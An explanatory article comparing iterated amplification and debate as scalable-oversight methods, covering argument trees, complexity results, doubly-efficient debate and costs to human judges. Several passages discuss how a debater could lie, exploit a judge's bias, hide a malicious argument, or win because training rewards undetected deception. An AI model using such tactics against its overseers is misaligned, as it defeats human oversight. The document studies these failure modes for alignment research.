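# Why alignment researchers came to prefer debate over iterated amplification

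## What are iterated amplification and debate?

Iterated amplification and debate are two methods for training AI systems on tasks whose results people cannot reliably judge unaided. They belong to scalable oversight, the branch of AI alignment research that studies how to supervise such systems. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of an AI model answer those, and the person combines the answers. The model then learns to give the combined answer by itself. In debate, two AI systems argue for competing answers and a person decides who won. Paul Christiano proposed amplification in 2016, and Geoffrey Irving came up with debate while working with him at OpenAI. The founding papers on both methods date from 2018, and Christiano and a colleague, Dario Amodei, co-wrote both.

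Both proposals respond to a difficulty with the training signal, the labels or rewards from which a model learns. For some tasks, a program can supply the signal, as in Go, where the rules determine who won. For others, a person can supply it by doing the task or judging the result. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of a robot doing a backflip, which a person may be unable to control through the movement but can still judge as good or bad.

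Some tasks are too complex for anyone to understand well enough to judge whether an AI system did them well. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the examples of setting economic policy, securing a large computer network and designing a transit system. Developers could wait to see how a transit system turns out, but each data point would take ten years. In practice, they use a proxy, something easy to measure that usually correlates with what they want, but the correlation can break down when a system optimises the proxy hard enough. For example, a system rewarded for users' reported satisfaction may learn to fake good results or manipulate users into giving high ratings.

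### Iterated amplification

In *Capability amplification*, Christiano (2016) gives a small early example in which a question-answering model does not know whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water. A person asks the model how to measure solubility, then how much salt dissolves in a litre of water (360 grams), then how much sugar does (2 kilograms), and concludes that sugar is about six times more soluble. Together, the person and the model have answered a question that the model could not answer alone.

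The 2018 paper turns this into a training loop. Amplifyᴴ(X) is the team made up of the person, H, and several copies of the model, X.

1. The team receives a question Q. H writes a subquestion, a copy of X answers it, H reads the answer and writes the next subquestion, and this goes on for a fixed number of rounds.
2. H uses the subanswers to write an answer A to the original question.
3. X trains on the pair (Q, A), so that it learns to produce in one step what the team produced in many. This step is distillation.
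4. The improved X takes the place of the old one in the team, and the loop begins again.

At first X answers at random, so H can answer only the questions that a person can answer unaided. X learns to copy those simple answers. H can then use X's help to answer slightly harder questions, which X learns to answer too, and the team of H and X stays a little better than X alone. Even if ten copies of X working together do only 10% better than one copy, and so divide the work inefficiently, the team's answers are still worth training on. To save human time, another model learns to imitate how H chooses subquestions and combines answers, and this model generates most of the training data.

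The loop uses no outside measure of a good answer. The standard is implicit in how H splits questions and puts the pieces back together, so the method depends heavily on the splitting, which researchers call decomposition. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) states two assumptions: that someone who sees a piece of a task can identify the smaller pieces it consists of, and that people can do the smallest pieces unaided, such as deciding whether one line in a log file looks suspicious. The paper's experiments tested neither assumption, because a hand-written program played the part of H.

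Replacing each model with what it imitates shows where the loop leads. After the first distillation, X imitates H. After the second, it imitates H with helpers that imitate H, and after the third, those helpers have helpers of their own. If the loop continued forever, X would imitate a person who can consult copies of themselves, each of whom can consult further copies, and so on. Christiano named this tree HCH, a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH". HCH serves as a definition of a good answer, roughly what a person would say with far more time and help than anyone has, and amplification is meant to approximate it.

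Each distillation loses some ability, so the method works only while amplification gains more than distillation loses. *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate* points out that HCH could play perfect chess by having each copy explore one possible move until the tree covered the whole game, but no model could learn to compress that search into a quick reply. The finished model also doesn't need to reason the way the team did. Christiano and colleagues use the tree to produce training data, and expect the model to find its own, often more holistic, route to the answers.

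### Debate

Irving described how he got from amplification to debate in *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), a Future of Life Institute podcast interview. He recalled long conversations with Christiano and a worry that elaborate decomposition would be too inefficient to compete with unsafe ways of building AI. He had also been considering a chain of explainers, in which one model answers, a second explains the answer, a third explains the explanation, and so on with no obvious stopping point. Then AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, became very strong with the help of a search through possible moves and countermoves. Irving saw that if the second model looked for flaws in the answer, and the third for flaws in the criticism, the chain would become a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Machine learning was evidently good at such games. OpenAI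 published the debate proposal in May 2018, five months before the full paper on amplification, which was the older idea.

In a debate, two debaters see the same question and each states an answer, which may be the same as the other's. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge reads the debate and picks the winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Each debater's reward depends only on whether it wins.

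The debaters learn by self-play, as the later Go programs did. Both are copies of one model, so they are evenly matched, and every improvement in one gives the other a harder opponent. People could not judge enough games, so a separate model learns to predict their verdicts and judges most games in their place. After training, the user can take the debating model's opening answer. If training has worked, that answer is a good one, because the model has learned that a bad answer invites a refutation.

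That last step depends on how well the opposing debater argues. Beth Barnes, who ran debates between people at OpenAI to find weaknesses in the rules, told the podcast host Daniel Filan in 2021 that a single transcript is evidence for the winning answer only if the losing side raised the relevant criticisms. The step also depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim, that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie. They regard this as an empirical claim that may be true in some settings and false in others. The rules don't require either debater to lie, and the hope is that after enough training both will tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

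### One question through both methods

The debate paper uses the question of where to go on vacation, and Barnes later worked through the same question using amplification. Suppose a traveller is choosing between Alaska and Bali.

Under amplification, the traveller asks copies of the model what flights to each place cost, what the climate is like, and whether either trip needs a passport that may not be ready. The model learned to handle the passport question in an earlier round, where it was split into when an ordinary passport would arrive and whether a faster service exists. Suppose the copies answer that Bali is warmer, that the flight there costs somewhat more, and that an ordinary passport would arrive too late but an expedited one takes two weeks. The traveller weighs these answers and writes "Bali", and the original question and this final answer become one training example. The traveller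 has to judge how much money a warmer beach is worth, and the model is meant to learn such value judgments along with the facts.

In debate, one copy of the model, Alice, answers Alaska. The other, Bob, answers Bali, which sounds warmer, and a judge who stopped there would give Bob the win. Alice replies that the passport won't arrive in time. Now Alaska looks right, until Bob mentions that the expedited service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no good answer, she concedes, and Bali wins. The debate ends when one debater sees nothing more to say that would change the verdict. It shouldn't end just because the judge feels certain, since the judge could have felt certain of Bali after Bob's first statement and then of Alaska after Alice's reply.

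Alice never mentioned flight prices. If they were enough to rule out Bali, she would have done better to raise them than the passport, so her silence is some evidence that they aren't. The same reasoning is behind the rule that Alice loses if she responds to Bali by proposing Hawaii. Changing her mind like this would be sensible in a conversation between friends, but in training it would let a debater abandon a beaten answer and start again, and the dispute would never narrow to a point that the judge can check.

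### A path through a tree

Amplification and debate both work on an argument tree, which contains all the subclaims an answer depends on, the subclaims of those, and so on down to facts a person can check. Amplification aims to cover the whole tree. The tree is exponentially large, so nobody writes it out. Instead, the model trains on examples from all over the tree, each consisting of one question and the subquestions directly beneath it, and has to generalise to the rest. A debate follows one branch from the top of the tree to the bottom.

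Irving starts from amplification to explain why checking one branch can be enough. Suppose a question splits into three subquestions and the model has answered all three. The person can trust the combined answer if every subanswer is right, but checking them all means checking everything beneath them. Instead, an opponent can name the subanswer most likely to be false. That subanswer is split in turn and the opponent picks again, until the dispute reaches something the person can verify. The record of those choices is a debate transcript. If the opponent is strong enough to find any false subanswer, and the most suspicious branch ends in a true statement, the rest of the tree must be sound too.

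Counting prime numbers shows how much smaller a debate is than a full amplification tree. Irving and colleagues use the example to illustrate debate, but the same halving also works for amplification. To count the primes below 1,048,576 (2^20), amplification would split the range in half, count the primes in each half, and add the two counts, splitting each half again in the same way. The full tree ends in over a million numbers, each of which needs testing. In a debate, Alice states the total and the count for each half. If her total is false, the count for at least one half must be false, and Bob says which. Alice then divides that half, Bob picks again, and after twenty rounds a single number remains for the judge to test. Apart from that test, the judge only has to do some addition. But if Bob ever picks a half that Alice counted correctly, her false total survives, so debate needs a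 capable opponent.

The two methods are similar but differ in who answers the subquestions and who chooses them. Christiano and colleagues stress that in amplification, an independent copy of the model answers each subquestion, with no stake in the answer to the main question. In debate, the subquestions are answered by a debater whose reward depends on defending its answer to the main question. The opponent, rather than the person, chooses the subquestions, and may notice some that the person would never have thought to ask.

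### What perfect play could achieve

In theory the two methods are equally powerful, because ideal versions of both can solve any problem in PSPACE. This is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with polynomial memory, meaning memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question, however long the computation takes. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with H, a program that runs in polynomial time. A debate with one statement and one reply then amounts to the formula ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y): for the question q, Alice can find a statement x such that, whatever reply y Bob gives, the judge rules for her. With a polynomial number of turns, perfect debaters can settle any problem in PSPACE, although the judge alone could solve only problems that take polynomial time. Amplification reaches the same class because PSPACE can also be defined as the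 problems that recursion of polynomial depth can solve. Irving and colleagues offer these results only as analogies, and the results assume a great deal. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, note that the original framework relied on an honest debater able to simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps, and they design protocols that need far fewer. Real models fall short of both perfect debaters and HCH. Since the ideal versions can solve the same problems, a preference for debate has to rest on how the two methods behave with models of limited strength and people who make mistakes.

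## Why would an opponent find errors that a decomposition misses?

When the debate paper came out in 2018, Wei Dai, a regular contributor to the forum LessWrong, asked there how Irving and colleagues thought debate and amplification would compare in practice. Irving replied that it was "too early to really distinguish" them, but he and Christiano gave reasons why debate might catch errors that amplification would miss. Irving added more in an interview the following year. Most of these reasons concern who looks for mistakes. In debate, an opponent wins by finding something wrong. Nobody has that job in amplification, where H splits the question as well as H can and the copies of the model answer whatever H asks.

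To compare amplification with debate, Irving and colleagues divide amplification into three modules: an Answerer that answers questions, a Questioner that writes subquestions, and a Checker that puts the subanswers together. The Answerer corresponds to one debater and the Checker to the judge. The Questioner takes the place of the second debater, but it learns by imitating the subquestions that people write, while the second debater learns by trying to beat the first. Amplification in this form therefore assumes that a human questioner can expose a lie, whereas debate needs only a trained opponent who can, so it might work even where good subquestions are "superhumanly difficult" to come up with.

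### The question nobody thinks to ask

Irving's example was hiring. In one experiment, researchers answered job advertisements with pairs of résumés that were identical except for the name, and résumés with white-sounding names got significantly more callbacks than those with black-sounding names. Suppose a well-meaning person uses amplification to decide whether to interview one of these candidates. They ask about experience and education, and their bias slightly skews the answer at each step. Asking "Am I deciding this because of the name?" would expose the problem, but it has never occurred to them that they might be biased. So they don't ask, and the model learns to reproduce their verdict.

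In a debate, if one debater recommends turning the candidate down, the other can warn the judge about bias from the candidate's name and direct attention to the candidate's experience. The second debater gains whenever this warning would change the verdict, even if the judge had never thought about bias. OpenAI expressed the same hope in its blog post on debate, that a judge who can follow only a few arguments would reward the debaters for sifting through all the others.

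But the debater earns its reward for changing the verdict, which it could also do by exploiting the bias. Irving told the Future of Life Institute that the résumé pairs would make a good test for this reason. If a debater could win by subtly using the name to make the judge fear the candidate, debate would have failed. So the opponent's help depends on the judge setting a bias aside once someone points it out. The callback experiment gives no evidence about whether judges do this, since nobody warned the employers.

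Amplification can also look for missing subquestions by asking for them. According to Irving, Christiano and Andreas Stuhlmüller, a founder of the research organisation Ought, leaned towards this approach. Their first subquestion about a vacation would be "What would be a good way to decide where to go on vacation?" The hiring version might be "What do people usually get wrong when they read résumés?", and a model with broad knowledge would probably mention names as a source of error. Irving thought this approach would soon lead to questions about questions about questions, while a debate can open with a proposed answer, such as "Bali" or "Alaska". He wanted to use the simplest kind of reasoning that a task allows, because people are more reliable at it. But he also said he was not the person to give a great argument for optimism about amplification.

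Dai proposed a harder case, designing a strong cryptosystem, which involves trying to break each candidate design. Dai supposed that under amplification H would have to be an expert codebreaker to split up that work, while a debate judge would only have to recognise a successful attack. Christiano disagreed, arguing that H can split "solve task X" into four subtasks: solve X, solve X again, generate a random candidate solution, and pick the best of the three. This takes no knowledge of codebreaking, and repeating it at every level amounts to trial and error. Christiano warned that this split is dangerous in the same way as reinforcement learning, because it selects whatever the evaluation favours. H can therefore find a flaw without insight into the problem, but only through the kind of search whose risks amplification was supposed to reduce.

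### An error deep in the tree

Christiano's own argument for debate concerns errors that are within the decomposition. Amplification trains on only a sample of the tree of subquestions, so it may never reach an error deep inside. In the forum exchange with Irving and Dai, Christiano said that a strategic debater could steer towards the error. He saw this way of choosing which subquestions to train on as debate's main advantage, and recalled it as his main argument for debate in 2015.

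In *Advisor games*, Christiano described an early relative of the method. A friendly and an adversarial adviser each recommend a decision to a human judge, who doesn't know which is which. If they disagree about the result of a long computation, they can keep dividing it, as in the prime-counting debate, until they disagree about only a single step. Christiano considered this a defect because it lets the judge confirm that an adviser ran an algorithm correctly, but the judge needed to know whether to trust the algorithm.

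A small tree shows how much an opponent could help by steering the judge towards an error. Suppose every question splits into three subquestions and the tree is six levels deep, which gives 3⁶ = 729 leaves. One leaf is false, and its error carries all the way up to the main answer. Someone who checks leaves at random has a 1 − (728/729)ᵏ chance of finding the false one within k checks, which reaches one half at about 505 checks, or 365 if they never check the same leaf twice. An opponent who always knows which branch contains the error reaches the false leaf in six choices, and the judge examines only that leaf. If the tree were twelve levels deep, random checking with repeats would take about 368,000 checks for an even chance, and the opponent would need twelve choices.

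The comparison is somewhat unfair to amplification. Random checks are a reasonable stand-in for how its training samples questions, but the model also generalises from the questions it sees. A model that gets one leaf wrong because of a misconception will probably get others wrong for the same reason, and correcting one may correct the others. Errors that come in groups are also much easier to find, so the opponent is most valuable when the error is isolated. If 73 of the 729 leaves were false, seven random checks would give a better than even chance of hitting one.

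The tree also doesn't cover Irving's hiring example, in which every leaf may be true and the problem is that H left out a branch. Checking the existing leaves wouldn't reveal the omission, so an opponent who can add a branch has an advantage that the number 505 doesn't measure.

### An opponent who sometimes picks the wrong branch

Barnes told Filan that a judge who had to choose where to look would "just be guessing", because only the debaters know which part of the argument will fail. But in the tree above, the opponent has to choose correctly six times in a row. If it picks the right branch 80% of the time at each step, it reaches the false leaf in 0.8⁶, or about 26%, of debates, and the lie survives in the rest. This success rate is still about 190 times higher than if the opponent chose branches at random.

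| Chance of picking the right branch at each step | Finds the error in six steps | Finds the error in twelve steps |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 26% | 7% |
| 89% | 50% | 25% |
| 95% | 74% | 54% |
| 99% | 94% | 89% |

Missing an error matters more in debate than these figures suggest, because training rewards the debater who got away with it. Suppose that two truthful debaters each win half their games. A debater who lies wins whenever the opponent fails to reach the false leaf, so lying wins more often than honesty if the opponent catches it less than half the time. With six steps, the opponent needs about 89% accuracy at each step to catch half the lies. Against an opponent with 80% accuracy, the liar wins 74% of its games, and training reinforces lying. At 95% accuracy, the liar wins only 26%, and training discourages it. In the supervised form of amplification, an undetected error also goes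 uncorrected, but training doesn't reward the model for hiding it.

Running several debates on the same answer would improve the chance of finding an error. If the opponent's mistakes were independent, an opponent that picks the right branch 80% of the time would have a 95% chance of reaching the false leaf at least once in ten debates, using sixty choices rather than hundreds of checks. But a model that overlooks the right branch once is likely to overlook it again for the same reason, so the gain would be smaller.

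Irving and colleagues noticed another problem with rewarding only wins. A Go player who is behind may start a large fight, which lowers their expected score but raises their chance of winning. A losing debater might similarly gamble by searching for a subtle argument that could prove important or by saying something misleading. The researchers suggested that the judge could instead give one debater a score between −1 and 1, and the other the negative of that score. A gamble that makes the average result worse would then lower the expected reward of the debater who takes it.

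An opponent who looks for errors will also find ones that hardly matter. Dai imagined Alice supporting an answer with many weak pieces of evidence and stating how confident she is in each. Even if she is honest and well calibrated, she will be overconfident about some of them. Her opponent, Bob, can pick half of the pieces, spend twice as long on each as she did, and attack the one where she went furthest wrong. Good answers that rest on a lot of weak evidence would tend to lose. Christiano was "relatively optimistic" that some mechanism could solve this.

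Barnes described a rule against aimless attacks. When each debater says that the other has made a mistake, either can choose which claim to examine next by giving up a small part of its score. An honest debater who knows of a real mistake gives up points a few times but gains more by exposing it, while a dishonest debater attacking a sound argument keeps losing points and finds nothing. Without the penalty, a dishonest debater could steer every debate into some trivial dispute and force a draw. The rule rewards accurate searching but can't make an opponent accurate, and an honest debater who knows that something is wrong but picks the wrong branch also loses points.

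### Short debates and the lone black swan

Irving was optimistic about debate mainly because even a short debate can cover many possibilities. Suppose a traveller is choosing among 1,024 vacation destinations and can only compare two at a time. Amplification can find the best one by repeatedly splitting the list in half and comparing the winners, which takes a tree ten levels deep. In a debate, Alice names a destination, and Bob names a better one if there is one. Two statements are enough however long the list is. In Irving's terms, the debate has constant depth, while the amplification tree has logarithmic depth.

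The difference comes from the branching factor, the number of options at each step. Irving expected a person to split a question into between two and ten subquestions, while a debater can reply with any sentence. In the tree with 729 leaves, an opponent who could choose among 27 branches at a time would need only two choices. Each would replace three choices among three branches, and an opponent who makes each of those correctly 80% of the time gets all three right about 51% of the time. So the shorter debate is an improvement if the opponent can pick the right branch out of 27 more than 51% of the time. An opponent who can see directly where the error lies might do this easily, but one who has to work down to it level by level would gain nothing from the shorter debate.

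Some questions are also hard to settle in a short debate. Naming a better destination refutes the claim that Alaska is best, but no single person's height refutes a claim about the average height of everyone in the world. The debaters would have to keep halving the population until one person was left, which takes about 33 rounds for eight billion people. In a shortcut Irving described, Alice states an average, someone picks a person at random, and Alice loses points based on the squared difference between her figure and that person's height. Her best strategy is to state the true average, because it minimizes the expected squared difference. He had no equally tidy answer for informal statistical judgments, such as a feeling, based on years of weather data, that it will rain tomorrow.

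Irving himself raised the most serious objection to short debates. Suppose one debater claims there are no black swans, and the whole world contains exactly one. The opponent can win in a single statement by pointing to the swan, but if it can't find the swan, the false claim wins. The judge has almost nothing to do, but the opponent may have to search the entire world. Irving said that the argument for short debates "leans a whole lot on debaters being very strong", and that real debaters would not be infinitely strong.

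His objection also limits Christiano's argument. An opponent improves most on random checking when a tree contains one isolated error, but an opponent of limited strength is also most likely to miss that kind of error. Some flaws may be too hard for either debater to find, including the one who introduced them.

An opponent that is as strong as the debater it has to catch doesn't need unlimited strength, so Irving and colleagues pit a model against a copy of itself. They also suggest letting each debater read the other's activations, the numbers its network computes as it runs, which would make intentional lies "trivial to discover if not to refute". Christiano also saw promise in sharing activations, but he put less weight on the debaters being copies, because a model may be better at arguing for one side of a question than the other.

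Years later, in a discussion of a newer debate protocol, Irving still thought debate needs an opponent who knows what the other debater knows. He expected the opponent to have this knowledge if the two debaters are similar and one can see the other's thoughts or context, but not if the debater making the claims is a much stronger or very different model. Even when the opponent can read the other debater's thoughts, they can only reveal errors that the debater is aware of. If the debater sincerely believes there are no black swans, the opponent still has to look for one.

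### What AlphaGo suggested

AlphaGo gave Irving a reason to think that training could produce such strong opponents. Its search through possible moves improved both its play during a game and its training signal, because the network learned from the better moves the search found.

This part of the story also supports amplification, because the search does the job of the team of H and X, and training the network on its results is distillation. Irving and colleagues say both methods could benefit from this kind of iteration. The story favours debate in particular because Go, like debate, is a two-player zero-sum game. Self-play matches each player with an equal from the start, so nobody has to design a curriculum.

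Irving also relied on a result about the difficulty of solving games. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. For a two-player zero-sum game small enough to write out in full, a computer can find an equilibrium in polynomial time. If there are more than two players, or their interests aren't exactly opposed, the problem is PPAD-complete, and nobody knows an efficient way to solve it in general. Irving expected algorithms for two-player zero-sum games to remain better than those for other games, so he liked to formulate safety as such a game.

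But he qualified his claim that machine learning could handle these games with "at least in this not too high branching factor case", and in the same interview he had attributed the power of short debates to their very high branching factor. This makes AlphaGo a weaker precedent for such debates. A Go player has at most 361 points on which to place a stone, while a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰ strings of ten words. Even if almost all of those strings are nonsense, the number of sensible statements is enormous. In *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out that existing online game-playing algorithms need computation in each round that grows polynomially with the number of available actions, which can be prohibitive when the actions are pieces of language. They instead used algorithms that call an oracle, a theoretical stand-in for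 an AI model.

Go also has rules that settle who won, whereas debate relies on a person's opinion or a model's prediction of it. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) adds that few problems come as two-player zero-sum games, but takes the successes in games as some evidence that debate could compete with other methods on a wider range of tasks.

Irving and colleagues knew of no theory explaining why self-play should converge to optimal play. They describe a cycle that could prevent it. Both debaters learn to be honest and, in the process, to point out flaws, but once neither is lying, they forget how to catch a lie. One of them then starts lying again and wins for a while. Training against a pool of older versions of the model sometimes prevents such cycles but isn't guaranteed to. The first AlphaGo used such a pool, and its successors succeeded without one.

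The 2018 paper left most of this game theory undone. As *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026) notes, it mentions the zero-sum game only briefly, without formalising or analysing it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues later showed that, for the problems their protocols cover, the debater arguing for the correct answer can secure the larger expected payoff with a limited amount of computation, whatever the other debater does. They present this as a justification for training by self-play, but it establishes only that a feasible honest strategy exists, not that training will find it. By 2024 researchers could try self-play debate on language models, and *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that this training made judges more accurate.

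### Giving amplification an opponent

These arguments all favour having an opponent, but amplification could have one too. The Questioner could learn to find the subquestions that best help the Checker see inconsistencies in the Answerer's answers, instead of learning from subquestions that people write. Irving and colleagues say that debate's advantage in depth then "goes away", as does the limit set by what a human questioner can think of. Amplification would then use self-play, so whatever encouragement AlphaGo provides would apply to it too, but it would also need a Questioner strong enough to find a rare counterexample.

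Amplification would also lose some of what set it apart from debate. Irving said in his forum reply that amplification seemed less adversarial because it used only supervised learning, but that neither he nor Christiano was happy to rely on this very much. Christiano expected to add reinforcement learning to amplification in the long run, which would bring the two methods closer together. The proposals were hard to rank because each could borrow the other's main features, and neither Irving nor Christiano ranked them in 2018.

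By March 2019 Irving leaned towards debate, which he called a bias. OpenAI had run one experiment with images and a very small number of informal debates between people. None of these compared debate with amplification, so his preference was based on argument. He was not confident that people could learn to split questions reliably enough for amplification to work. He thought debate might be "cognitively kinder" to them because somebody else would point out the counterarguments.

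## Is a debate cheaper to judge?

Irving's remark about kindness was about how much skill a method requires of people. Under amplification, they have to split questions without leaving out anything important, and he expected this to take a fair amount of training. Supervision also takes people's time for each verdict, and computation to train and run the AI systems. A method can require less of one of these and more of another.

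### One bad passage in a long book

In an interview with the Future of Life Institute, Irving illustrated how debate saves time with two debaters who each write a 300-page book on metaethics, then debate which is better. If one has hidden a subtle, malicious argument in the middle, the other only has to point to it, and the judge reads that passage instead of the book. A debater who expects this does best to leave such arguments out. At 250 words a minute, a 100,000-word book takes nearly seven hours to read, while a 500-word passage takes two minutes. Holding one debate about the whole book also takes far less work than debating each word separately, which Irving called "a silly, very expensive process".

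The example works because the fault is in one place. If a book is slightly biased in the same direction on every page, no single passage will show the fault. Amplification doesn't require anyone to read the whole book either. Christiano and colleagues discuss a hundred-page design document, and a person can ask about smaller and smaller parts of it until each question depends on an isolated fact. Both methods therefore spare people most of the reading, but in debate an opponent picks the passage they read.

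A judge who reads only one passage still has to understand it. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. One debater, Alice, says the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. The other, Bob, says the lemma follows from an earlier theorem, and they continue until they disagree about a single inference. Even a judge who doesn't know what a free functor is can see that it is unique if both debaters accept that it is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, and that forgetful functors and left adjoints are unique. Irving and colleagues expected this example to leave readers uneasy, and they wondered whether a debater could slip in a step that only looks logical.

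Judges in a debate don't have to think up the right questions, but they do have to apply unfamiliar rules strictly. For example, exposing one flaw is enough to win, so if Bob makes a moving argument and a misleading one, and Alice refutes only the misleading one, the judge should rule against Bob even if the moving argument still sways them.

### Counting human judgments

The 2018 theory allowed the judge any polynomial amount of work and gave the debaters unlimited computing power, so it couldn't show whether debate was practical with limited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues addressed this in 2023 with doubly-efficient debate, in which both the judge and the honest debater have limited resources. Their motivating task is drafting a legal contract. Misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions, so every passage has to be right, but experts can't read every draft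 that a model produces in training.

They treat the task as a computation with T steps. At some steps, the computation sends a question to an oracle, a black box that returns yes or no and stands for human judgment. The debaters predict the oracle's answers from what they have learned about people, which costs no human time. When the judge consults the oracle, a real person has to answer. The simplest protocol has three stages:

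1. Alice carries out the whole computation and writes down every step, including her predictions of what people would say.
2. Bob checks her work by carrying out the computation himself, and names a step that he thinks is wrong.
3. The judge looks only at that step and the earlier entries it depends on. If the step is a human judgment, a person answers that one question.

If people always give the same answer to the same question, the honest debater always wins, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. For a task that takes T steps, the honest debater needs time proportional to T log T, which is not much more than doing the task takes. The number of human judgments is constant, however long the task is, and the judge's other work grows only with log T and the length of the question.

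The guarantee assumes that an honest Bob can rerun the computation and find the false step. It doesn't hold when he can't, and a later protocol called prover-estimator debate tries to handle those cases. The guarantee also assumes that a person could check the full written reasoning, given enough time, and that the oracle is right. If people systematically misjudge some kind of question, the protocol reproduces their mistake.

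People also disagree with one another, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend the protocol to an oracle that answers at random with fixed probabilities. Suppose a researcher wants a review of whether caffeine helps students learn, and Alice excludes a study as flawed. She has to state how likely a person is to agree, say 75%. If Bob objects, several people look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%.

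The random version also has to stop Alice from choosing random outcomes that favor her. In 2018 Irving and colleagues had no protocol for a simulation with random steps, because a liar could pick outcomes that each looked plausible but together were very improbable. In the newer protocol, both debaters supply a random number at each step, and the sum, wrapped around to stay between 0 and 1, decides the outcome. Neither debater can control the sum if the other chooses honestly.

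This version also assumes that the computation is K-Lipschitz, meaning that if every probability in the oracle shifts by at most δ, the probability that the final answer is yes shifts by less than Kδ. The number of human judgments then grows with K², and the honest debater's time grows with K²T log T. The honest side wins at least 60% of debates, and repeating the debate raises this figure.

K is small only when slight changes in the probabilities of many judgments have little effect on the final answer. Suppose a contract is acceptable only if people approve all of its 1,000 clauses, and they are certain to approve each one. If the chance of approving each clause fell from 100% to 99.9%, the chance that the whole contract passes would fall to about 37%, so K is at least about 630. K² is then at least roughly 400,000, far more than the 1,000 judgments needed to check every clause. The contract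 would fit the theorem better if the computation took a majority vote of several people on each clause, provided that people clearly favored one answer. The debaters would predict most of those votes, so the extra votes would take computation rather than human time.

A constant number of judgments can also be large. With K = 1, the protocol in the 2023 paper has the judge collect about 20 million opinions on the disputed step. Tighter constants are surely possible, but the result only establishes how the judge's work grows, not how much work a real debate would require.

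*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) instead counts the bits the judge has to read. For a computation of s logic gates, log₂ s + 3 bits are enough. With a million gates this is about 23 bits, of which 20 locate the gate that Bob disputes and three give its claimed output and two inputs. With a trillion gates it is about 43. If the answer depends on every bit of an n-bit input, the judge must read at least log₂ n bits, and choosing at random what to read saves at most about three.

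These figures assume debaters with unlimited computing power, and Alice still has to write out the value of every gate. Counting bits is also a poor measure of human effort, because comparing three bits takes no expertise, while deciding whether a study is flawed may take an afternoon. The paper leaves open how questions about human values would change the count.

### A fair comparison with amplification

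In a tree with six levels of three-way splits, a person working through amplification by hand would split 364 questions and answer the 729 at the bottom, for a total of 1,093 pieces of work. In a debate where Alice writes out the same tree, the person checks one piece. With twelve levels, amplification would take about 797,000 pieces of work, while the person judging the debate would still check one.

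In iterated amplification, a person only splits the question at hand and combines the answers, however deep the tree of subquestions beneath it is, because distillation has already trained the model to answer the subquestions. A second model learns to do even this work by imitating the person. In experiments by Christiano and colleagues, a program stood in for the person, and the second model learned from between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to it, depending on the task. Ordinary supervised learning on the same tasks needed tens of millions of correct answers. The researchers expected realistic tasks to need many more demonstrations, because their programs split questions in very simple ways.

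Debate also saves human time by training a model to predict verdicts. Irving and colleagues argue that if judging a debate is easier than taking part in one, this model can be less capable than the debaters and so needs less data. Christiano and colleagues similarly argue that splitting a question with the model's help is easier than answering it alone. To compare the two methods fairly, we need to know how many human examples each method's model needs and how long a person takes to provide one. The 2018 papers can't settle this, because neither team trained a model on human verdicts or decompositions.

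A judge can probably give a verdict faster than a person can write a good set of subquestions, but the model learns less from a verdict. It covers the whole debate and doesn't show which statement decided it, whereas amplification gives feedback at every step. Debate could therefore take more human time in total if training needs many more verdicts.

| Method | Human time | Human skill | Computation |
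|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification by hand | Every question in the tree | Splitting questions and combining answers | None |
| Amplification with distillation | A sample of single splits during training | Splitting questions and combining answers | About twice that of supervised learning per question in the 2018 experiments |
| Doubly-efficient debate, consistent human answers | One disputed step per debate that a person judges | Checking a step that someone else selected | About T log T for an honest debater on a task of T steps |

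The figures for computation are not directly comparable, because Christiano and colleagues measured the computation used in training on toy problems, while the debate figure is a theoretical bound on one debate. Irving and colleagues also worried that a model might need more capacity to argue well than to know the answer. In that case, developers might prefer a less safe method that produced a stronger model.

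### Average height and other sums of small facts

Debate saves the judge much less work when an answer depends on many facts that each matter very little. One example is the average height of everyone in the world. The debaters halve the population about 33 times. They need averages for smaller and smaller groups, and the judge has to understand how they define each group.

Irving's randomised shortcut, which scores Alice's figure against the height of one person picked at random, takes only about two steps. But one draw is very weak evidence of whether she told the truth. If heights have a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, her expected penalty is 100 when she is exactly right and 101 when she is off by one centimetre. It would take about 1,600 draws to distinguish that gap from noise at two standard errors, and 64 for an error of five centimetres.

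These numbers depend on the accuracy required, not the size of the population, so sampling still takes far less work than measuring everyone. The noise also matters less in training, where rewards average out over many debates. But someone who wants to rely on a single answer needs many draws, so a two-step debate may still take a lot of work.

An opponent is little help here because if Alice overstates the average by a centimetre, Bob can't name a person whose height refutes her. Random sampling works because the average gives everyone equal weight and anyone can be measured. A forecaster who feels that it will rain tomorrow has no comparable list of cases to sample from, and may not know how much each past day influenced that feeling. Irving thought that if debate couldn't use this kind of statistical intuition, it might not be able to compete with other forms of machine learning.

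### Checking one system without an opponent

If a wrong answer requires many false facts, a judge can find one of the false facts by checking at random, without an opponent's help. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) build on this in *How to Avoid Debate* to design protocols in which a judge questions a single system that may be lying. They object that debate needs two equally capable systems, at least one of them truthful.

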